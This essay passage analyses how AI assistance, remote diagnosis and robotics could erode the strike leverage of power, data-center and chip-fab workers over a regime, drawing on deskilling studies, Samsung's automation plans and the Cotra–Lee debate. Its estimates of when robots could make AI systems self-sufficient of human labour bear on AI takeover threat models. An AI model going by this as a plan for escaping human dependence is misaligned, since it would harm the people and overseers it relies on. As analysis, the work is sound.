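Tacit knowledge used to limit deskilling because managers can't write instructions for skills that nobody can explain. AI weakens that limit by learning from examples. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some agents got it before others, so the researchers could compare over time those who had it with those who didn't.

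Agents who used the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 percent, while the best gained little speed and gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

If AI shortened training by the same proportion for the thousand gas and generator workers in the earlier example, the regime could replace them in four weeks instead of twelve, and their strike would put pressure on it for two weeks instead of six. The regime would lose $100 million, no more than the raise would cost, so it would have no reason to grant the raise, even though machines had replaced none of the strikers.

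Such a large saving is unlikely for many maintenance jobs. Customer support agents type their answers, so the AI had access to nearly everything they did. A mechanic also relies on touch and practiced movements, and a mistake can wreck a turbine. The support assistant helped most with fairly rare problems, where agents had little experience but the software had enough examples. When it had too few, it sometimes made no suggestion. A large data center produces thousands of records of failed drives, but a particular fault in an EUV machine may have happened only a few times anywhere.

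The study also gives a regime a reason to keep some experts. The best agents increasingly followed the AI's advice, even though doing so made their work slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if top workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the AI may be less able to solve new problems.

### Whether people lose skills they stop using

AI could also narrow the gap between experts and novices by making experts worse. Some of the few direct measurements come from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can highlight suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers did without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it and in the three months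 after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a drop of about a fifth. But the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the season or a change in the kind of patient could explain part of the drop.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimeters across.

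| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Six experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but after adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that these doctors were no better afterward than at the start. The experienced doctors hardly changed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among experienced doctors.

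*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better examinations, though the study included only six people. Support agents also kept some of their gains from an AI assistant when it broke down. Whether people lose or gain skills may depend on whether they were still learning and how closely they paid attention.

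Among maintenance tasks, colonoscopy is most like inspecting wafers or turbine blades for defects. It is weaker evidence about finding out why a generator keeps tripping. A few months of AI use also can't show what would happen to a technician who relied on it for ten years.

If operators lost so much skill that they were no better than novices with AI, the regime could easily replace them, but only while the AI worked. If the AI failed, the regime would have no competent operator to take over. A strike by power plant workers could cause that failure, because the AI that guides replacement operators needs electricity and a network. The regime could protect itself by keeping a small computer with its own battery at each station to run the AI.

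### Diagnosis from outside the fab

One person can diagnose a faulty machine from elsewhere, and another can then repair it. Samsung has begun to make this easier. ETNews reported in June 2026 that the company was sharing manufacturing data with suppliers in real time through a platform that more than 60 companies, most of them equipment makers, had joined. Samsung had previously kept such data to itself for security reasons and still shared only some of it. It wants to use the pooled data to train AI, catch defects sooner and eventually run fabs without people.

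Suppliers can use the platform to diagnose some faults from live data instead of sending a technician to the fab, according to Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*. Saleem presents the plan as an answer to the union's victory in May. Automation may well weaken the union, but Samsung already had this goal in January 2024, before the company had ever had a strike, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung plans to achieve full automation in fabs by 2030* (2024).

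Remote diagnosis closely fits Braverman's description, because someone elsewhere does the thinking and the person at the machine follows instructions. Samsung's own engineers would lose some leverage even if they all kept their jobs. Some of that leverage would pass to the equipment makers' engineers, who would know more about how the fab ran and could do much of their work from another country.

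A regime might not welcome that exchange, because it would depend even more on suppliers that a foreign government could order to disconnect. It would be safer if AI learned to make the diagnoses instead. The suppliers' engineers may be training that AI by sharing data and helping to label faults, much as the recent graduates in Shenzhen record their work on lithography parts.

### Untrained people with earpieces

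Cotra and Lee also disagreed about how many people AI would need if it directed them through cameras and earpieces. Cotra asked whether about a thousand unskilled people could keep a large population of AI systems running while millions of robots did most of the physical work.

Lee thought the number of people needed would be more like tens of millions, because jobs such as mining, logging, and replacing cables on telephone poles and in crawl spaces are too scattered for one group to cover. Lee also argued that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could use a thousand humanoid robots instead, even if they broke down every week and it had to keep repairing or replacing them.

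Lee's objection seems strong for an entire economy that has to mine its own materials and build its own machines, but it gives much less reason to think power station staff would keep their leverage. To outlast a six-month strike, a regime would only need to keep its most important generators and servers running with the parts it already had, which might take a few thousand substitutes at a small number of sites.

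Substitutes taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece could do some of the work. The AI could find a failed drive, light up the right slot and check through a camera that the new one was in place. Substitutes could also read gauges and connect a fuel hose. But spoken instructions can't give someone the steady hands to weld a high-pressure pipe, and one wrong movement could kill a beginner working on a live power line. The AI would also miss things that an experienced operator notices on a walk around the plant, such as a faint smell of burning, unless somebody had installed a sensor for them.

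In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that a person who only carries out a computer's instructions is acting as a "transducer," a part that turns a signal into an action, and that a machine would do this more reliably. People also respond more slowly when they follow advice than when they know what to do next, and they get no practice at thinking for themselves. A regime might accept these drawbacks where no robot has good enough hands, and use people this way until one does.

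Workers guided by camera and earpiece could still refuse. They would be within reach of the equipment, and a sudden refusal during a delicate repair could do real damage. But the camera would also record them, and the regime could give the earpiece to someone else. Unlike experienced operators, they would need many others to refuse with them, as ordinary citizens do in a general strike.

### The work that automation leaves behind

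Bainbridge's main argument, by contrast, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Engineers who try to design people out of a system automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Operators then have less to do on a normal day but face the hardest problems when something goes wrong.

Operators who mostly monitor automatic controls are also badly prepared to take over. They lose the fine timing that comes from controlling a process by hand. Even a motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour when little happens on the screen. Operators who run a plant manually sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its condition, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they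 no longer can.

Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. The remedy was regular practice, either on the real controls or in a simulator. At one plant, operators apparently got this practice on their own by switching the process to manual at night unless managers were there. A regime that kept distrusted operators away from the controls might therefore make them less able to save the plant.

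*Ironies of Automation* is more than forty years old and describes operators who supervised computers that followed fixed rules. Current AI can diagnose some faults that no programmer planned for, so it can do some of the work Bainbridge expected to leave to people. But designers still have to decide what happens when the AI is wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to procedures and training, which work only because people adapt them to the situation. This is also why work-to-rule, in which workers follow procedures exactly, does harm.

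Bainbridge's discussion of shutdowns helps to distinguish jobs where AI weakens workers from those where it may strengthen a few of them. If a process is cheap and simple to stop, the controls can stop it and wait. A failed server, for example, can sit idle for weeks while others do its work. A power grid, however, has to stay in balance from second to second and is difficult to restart after a blackout. Automatic systems have to handle the fastest failures, but people may have to deal with slower problems that nobody foresaw.

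The table applies this reasoning to the main maintenance tasks. The entries are judgments, because nobody has measured how AI changes these workers' leverage.

| Task | What AI could take over soonest | What would still need experience | Leverage before the jobs disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing failed servers and drives | Finding the fault and guiding the swap | Very little | Falls quickly |
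| Running a power station on a normal day | Adjusting output and handling routine alarms | Noticing when the automation is wrong | Falls for most operators |
| Recovering a station or grid from an unusual failure | Suggesting causes and steps | Deciding what to do when equipment behaves unexpectedly | Holds, or rises for a few |
| Welding, line work and turbine overhauls | Inspection and planning | Practiced hands | Falls slowly |
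| Fixing common faults in chipmaking tools | Diagnosis from live data | Delicate repairs | Passes partly to equipment makers |
| Solving new faults in EUV machines | Searching past cases | Finding a cause that nobody has recorded | Rises for a few engineers |

The few people who become more important would be essential only when something failed that the AI couldn't fix, so a strike might end before anyone needed them. Delta, the Illinois supercomputer, had an outage about every 142 days, not counting maintenance. If outages came at random and each required an expert, an eight-week strike would have about a one-in-three chance of coinciding with one. If better automation reduced such failures to one every two years, the chance would fall to about 7 percent.

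These experts would do better to keep working and refuse to help when a serious failure came. The regime would then have only the reserve time its other sites could provide, and it would have to find another way to solve a problem that its AI had failed to solve. But the experts would have to agree on their demands in advance, under the same surveillance that made an ordinary strike so hard to organize, and there would be so few of them that the regime could afford to make each one rich.

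## How soon robots could replace the workforce

A regime that paid a few experts to stay loyal would still depend on them. To end that dependence, it would need machines that could do both routine work and repairs, and factories that could build enough of those machines. Companies have already automated much of the routine work, but people still do most of the repairs.

### What machines do now

In a modern fab, automatic carriers take wafers from one tool to the next, and software corrects many of the settings. People still maintain the tools, supply parts and look after the building, ETNews reported in November 2026. In some older fabs, where carrying is not fully automated, workers still move containers of wafers themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot Charging* (2026).

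Packaging, in which a factory encases finished chips and adds their electrical connections, has traditionally needed many more workers. In 2023 Samsung began running packaging lines in South Korea that it called unmanned. Tsai and Lin's *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency* reports company figures showing that conveyor belts, elevators and wafer-transfer machines cut the manpower on these lines by 85 percent, and that equipment failed 90 percent less often. About a fifth of Samsung's packaging lines were automated this way at the time.

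The operators moved to a control center, where they manage the equipment and watch for faults. "Unmanned" meant that nobody worked beside the machines, but a smaller group still ran them. If those people walked out, they might stop several lines at once, much as a few workers could halt an assembly line.

In data centers, software detects a failed server and restarts it or moves its work elsewhere. Robotic arms have fetched tape cartridges in storage libraries for decades, because every cartridge has the same shape and every slot has a known position. AI servers are much harder for a robot to handle because they are heavy and densely cabled, and many have coolant hoses that can leak if connected badly. Technicians still do most of the part swapping, cabling and cooling repair.

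Power companies have gone further toward normal operation without people. Many hydroelectric plants and most substations run with nobody on site, and crews drive out when something breaks. Drones inspect power lines, and walking robots patrol some power stations to read gauges and look for overheating. Some line crews use remote-controlled arms to hold live wires. These machines find faults sooner and make the work safer, but most repairs still need a crew.

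| Work | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving wafers | Nearly all of it in modern fabs | Carry containers at some older fabs |
| Controlling chipmaking processes | Measure wafers and correct many settings | Deal with problems the software can't correct |
| Maintaining chipmaking tools | Record data and help to diagnose faults | Clean chambers and replace parts |
| Repairing data center hardware | Find faults and restart servers | Swap parts, run cables and fix cooling |
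| Running power stations | Adjust output and inspect some equipment | Handle unusual failures, repairs and overhauls |
| Maintaining power lines | Inspect lines and cut off faulty sections | Replace wires, poles and transformers |

### Samsung's plan for fabs without people

Samsung wants robots to do maintenance too. According to industry sources cited by ETNews, its chip division has set up a robotics team that plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that the first target will probably be preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. Edaily, which searched South Korea's patent database, reports that Samsung also wants to link several kinds of robot in one system to handle irregular jobs.

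Preventive maintenance is a sensible job to automate first, because staff repeat the same tasks on many similar tools, which gives an AI plenty of examples to learn from. Automating it would also weaken the technicians' leverage quite soon. If robots regularly cleaned the etching and deposition chambers, a fab could keep running without its technicians until something unexpected broke.

Mobile fab robots still lack common charging standards. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly working on them together (Chen 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*), but EconoTimes reports that the companies have no approved specification or schedule.

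Samsung aimed to remove people by 2030 even before the 2026 pay dispute. It had this goal for its packaging plants in 2023 and, as SemiMedia reported, for its fabs by January 2024. Shilov's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* links the goal to new sensors that measure how evenly plasma, the electrically charged gas used in etching, covers a wafer.

Other plans from 2024 support this. In March a Samsung executive described a project to build digital twins, or detailed virtual copies, of the company's chip factories by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily (2024). By November the South Korean chip industry had a working group on standards for fully automated fabs, as Shim describes in *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*. Competing companies share this effort, so a dispute at one company can't explain it.

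Samsung's public statement is more cautious than the press reports. On March 1, 2026, Samsung (2026) announced it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. AI agents would plan production and repairs, and humanoid and specialized robots would work on the lines. Samsung gave quality, efficiency, productivity and safety as its reasons. It did not promise factories without people, single out its chip fabs or mention the union.

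The claim that the plan is meant to break the union comes from commentators. In June, Xu Chao of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn called it a strategic counterattack to win back bargaining power from the workers, and Saleem made a similar argument. The plan may have that effect, and the threatened strike may have given Samsung a reason to pursue a goal it already had faster.

Samsung may also build some of the robots itself. Its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a June disclosure to investors, includes a humanoid robot production line in Gumi as part of an investment program that runs to 2040. But if the first maintenance robots enter the fabs in 2028, the company will have only two years to reach its 2030 goal. It could perhaps remove most people from the fab floor by then, as it did on the packaging lines. Fabs that could run and repair themselves without any staff,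 on site or remote, would probably take considerably longer.

### Ten years or fifty

Self-sufficient AI would require robots in mines, power stations and robot factories as well as fabs. Cotra wrote in her January 2026 post that it might exist within five years. In her debate with Lee, her median forecast was 10 years or less and his was 50 years. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

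Cotra and Lee disagree less about how clever AI will become than about how soon robots could replace workers. Cotra recalled a post in which Lee wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough robot bodies, or good enough ones.

Lee's main worry about robot bodies is their hands. Robots can walk and dance, but picking up a fragile object takes exactly the right amount of force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

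Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because of their software rather than their hardware. If so, a software update could make thousands of existing robots useful at once. If Lee is right that their hands are inadequate, manufacturers would have to design new hands before building new robots.

Lee also points out that a human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot that had to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying. Simpler robots have also spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots, which carry lunches along sidewalks at four miles an hour, seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because repairs and human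 help use up the small profit.

Starship had to deliver lunches at a profit, but a regime that feared a strike would accept expensive robots. Cotra argues in her post that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks are unlikely to delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works, because the industry is lightly regulated and eager to automate itself. Lee's evidence of slow adoption is therefore weaker for fabs than for sidewalk delivery. His evidence about reliability still applies, because repairing a turbine is harder than delivering lunch.

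Fabs also depend on tacit knowledge. Lee describes thousands of people in Taiwan who each know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain problem. He guesses that fabs have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines, including at night. If that is right, the knowledge fabs still need from people is the hardest kind to automate. He also suspects that fab construction in America may be slow because this knowledge is hard to pass on, rather than because there are too few workers.

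Cotra expects financial incentives to overcome this. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anyone who could train AI to do a fab technician's job would help relieve one of the industry's worst shortages. Samsung's choice of preventive maintenance suggests that robots might learn the repeated jobs first, and that workers who deal with faults that rarely recur might keep their leverage longest.

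Collier raised a harder problem for Cotra's forecast. A company has good reason to train an AI on the details of a TSMC fab, but much less reason to do the same for each of the thousands of obscure products that fabs, mines and power stations use. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do these jobs, much as one language model learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code by training on a broad range of text. That would require robots to generalize in the physical world as well as language models do with text. Lee expects companies to keep buying cheaper specialized machines and hiring a person for the last 1 percent of the job, so he would treat a boom in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong.

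### What yearly doubling would achieve

Cotra asked Lee what would follow if robots as capable as human bodies existed and factories doubled their output of them every year. Suppose factories build 10,000 in the first year, 20,000 in the second and 40,000 in the third. After *n* years, the total is:

**Robots built = 10,000 × (2^n − 1)**

The total reaches 5.1 million robots after nine years and 10.2 million after ten. A robot working 120 hours a week could put in as many hours as three full-time employees, so 10 million robots might do the work of 30 million people. That is roughly the scale of the workforce Cotra guesses today's AI depends on, which is tens of millions of people.

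If the robots wear out, most of the output goes to replacing them. If each robot lasts only a week, the fleet never exceeds one week's production. To keep 10 million working, factories would have to make 10 million a week, or 520 million a year. Output reaches that level in year seventeen.

| How long each robot lasts | Yearly output needed to keep 10 million working | When yearly doubling gets there |
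|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | None, once there are 10 million | Year 10 |
| One year | 10 million | Year 11 |
| One month | 120 million | Year 15 |
| One week | 520 million | Year 17 |

On these assumptions, robots that last only a week would delay the process by just seven years, because continued doubling makes up for almost any defect. But 520 million robots a year would be more than five times the number of cars and trucks the world now builds. At $30,000 each, they would cost $15.6 trillion a year, more than a tenth of world output. Nobody would spend that on machines that broke in a week, so the doubling would stop long before year seventeen unless the robots improved.

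Factories would more likely repair a robot with a worn elbow than throw it away. Suppose each repair takes eight hours. If 10 million robots each break down once a week and only people can fix them, the repairs need 2 million full-time workers. If the robots break down once a year instead, about 40,000 workers are enough. If robots can fix one another, even weekly breakdowns take up only about 7 percent of their working time. Reliability therefore matters mainly until robots can do their own repairs. Until then, a regime that had replaced its power station staff with robots could still face a strike by the people who repair them.

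### Whether output could keep doubling

Cotra and Lee roughly agree on how fast production could grow once it starts. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots. With yearly doubling from 10,000, the total would pass 100 million in year 14 and a billion in year 17, both within his range. They disagree about whether today's robots count as the start. Cotra says factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. Lee replies that these are nowhere near as good as a human body, so for him the 10 to 20 years have not begun.

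Doubling every year for a decade would be exceptionally fast for a large manufactured product. Even electric car sales, known for their rapid growth, rose by an average of 56 percent a year, from about 120,000 worldwide in 2012 to about 10 million in 2022. If robot output started at 10,000 a year and grew at that rate, the cumulative total would pass 10 million in year fifteen rather than year ten. If each robot lasted only a week, there would not be 10 million working at once until year twenty-six.

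Electric cars may be a poor guide to how fast robot production could grow, since carmakers had to find a buyer for each one and a petrol car could already do the same job. A robot that could replace a worker would be easy to sell. At $30 an hour, 120 hours of work a week would be worth $3,600, so a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in a little over eight weeks. Demand is therefore unlikely to limit production.

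Supply is a bigger obstacle. The early doublings can draw on existing industries, since carmakers already use motors, batteries, sensors and metal parts in huge quantities. Later ones need new mines, smelters, parts factories and fabs, and a fab alone takes years to build. People would do most of this building until robots could take over. A robot workforce would therefore depend for years on the workers it was meant to replace, and they would have the most leverage over a ruler in a hurry to finish.

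In a 2025 essay, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe an "industrial explosion" in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology, these robots and factories could double about once a year. The third stage, with tiny self-copying machines, could be much faster.

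If they are right, yearly doubling is physically possible even at large scale. But the second stage assumes that robots have already replaced human labor, including the hands and tacit knowledge that Lee worries about. Until then, the speed of growth depends on people who can still refuse to work. The essay is therefore better evidence that workers would lose their leverage quickly after full automation than that full automation is near.

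Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how difficult it would be to build any particular technology. It criticizes, for example, Cotra's claim that a vast population of superhuman AI systems could develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it did all AI research, but doubts that a lack of skilled labor is the only thing that keeps people from building such technologies.

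This criticism affects Cotra's ten-year forecast, although it does not apply directly to ordinary robots, which factories already make. Cotra sees a second route to self-sufficient AI, in which a superintelligent system might invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves and make robot hands and elbow motors irrelevant. She thinks nobody can put a very low probability on this. Lee disagrees with her about how quickly such a system could discover radically new technology, and Epoch AI's point supports him insofar as nobody has worked out the steps.

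Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what AI can do, and estimating how long the technology would take. The only public example it knew of is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labor and found that it could double within weeks. Someone could do the same for a robot that cleans an etching chamber or splices a live power line.

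Cotra similarly wants a detailed map of what people and robots each do at TSMC, in power production and in the rest of the supply chain. She would use it to track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Without it, she and Lee are guessing at that number, which matters most to both forecasts.

### Upkeep without growth

A regime would not need AI to be self-sufficient. Cotra's post divides self-sufficiency into keeping AI systems running and making more of them. To keep running, the systems need robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings. To multiply, they also need to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, build data centers and add new power sources.

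A regime whose only aim was to stay in power could keep its existing facilities running and postpone most expansion, which takes many workers. ETNews reported in November 2026 that an average of 20,000 people a day, seven days a week, had been building SK Hynix's first fab at Yongin, south of Seoul. A regime that already had enough computing power would not need another fab, so it would not need robots to replace those workers.

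The regime could also put off replacing the people inside existing fabs. If it needed only a tenth of its older chips, it could keep running on them for about eight years, even at a fairly high failure rate. It would only have to replace the people who refused to work for it, whereas self-sufficient AI would have to replace even Lee's miner in Chile. Most of the world would still be at work, and the regime could buy copper from anyone willing to sell.

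Suppose a regime has 100 large computing sites, and each needs 1,000 people to run it and its power supply. If a robot works at half a person's speed but for 120 hours a week, it does the work of one and a half people on 40-hour weeks. The regime would then need about 67,000 robots, compared with the 10 million in the earlier calculation.

| | To maintain 100 sites | To sustain and expand a whole economy |
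|---|---|---|
| Robots needed | About 67,000 | About 10 million |
| Year reached if robots last indefinitely | Year 3 | Year 10 |
| Year reached if each lasts a week | Year 10 | Year 17 |

Both columns start in the year when factories first make 10,000 robots that are good enough, and the left column assumes the regime gets all of them. In both rows, the regime could replace its own workers seven years before robots could support a growing economy.

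A regime could even afford robots that wear out too quickly for any company to buy. One campus with 1,000 workers would need about 670 robots. If each cost $30,000 and lasted a week, the campus would use up nearly 35,000 a year, at a cost of about $1 billion. Paying each worker $1 million a year to stay loyal would cost about the same. A ruler who trusted machines more than people might choose the robots, but that one campus would need at least as many each year as the whole world now makes.

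If robots were more durable, the regime could stockpile them, as governments once stockpiled coal. If each lasted a year in use, keeping 67,000 at work for eight years would take about 540,000. With yearly doubling, factories would have built that many by year six. After that, a strike at the robot factories might take years to affect the regime.

The work would be just as hard even if it took fewer robots. Someone or something with good hands would still have to weld pipes, overhaul turbines and find out why a generator kept tripping. A few tasks might become easier if the regime rebuilt its sites to suit robots. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs. Changing 100 sites would be far cheaper than changing every workplace in a country, but the people who made the changes would know they were meant to let robots do the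 work.

Robots would probably not replace the regime's most critical workers first. The regime could stop hiring builders at once and do without fab workers for years. Robots might then swap server parts in racks built for automation. Line crews, turbine mechanics and the operators who handle unusual failures would probably be among the last replaced, and a strike by them could still shut down the computers within days.

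Rivalry with another country could force the regime to give up this shortcut. To keep up, it would need new fabs and power stations, and it would depend on builders, field engineers and miners until its robots could do their work too.
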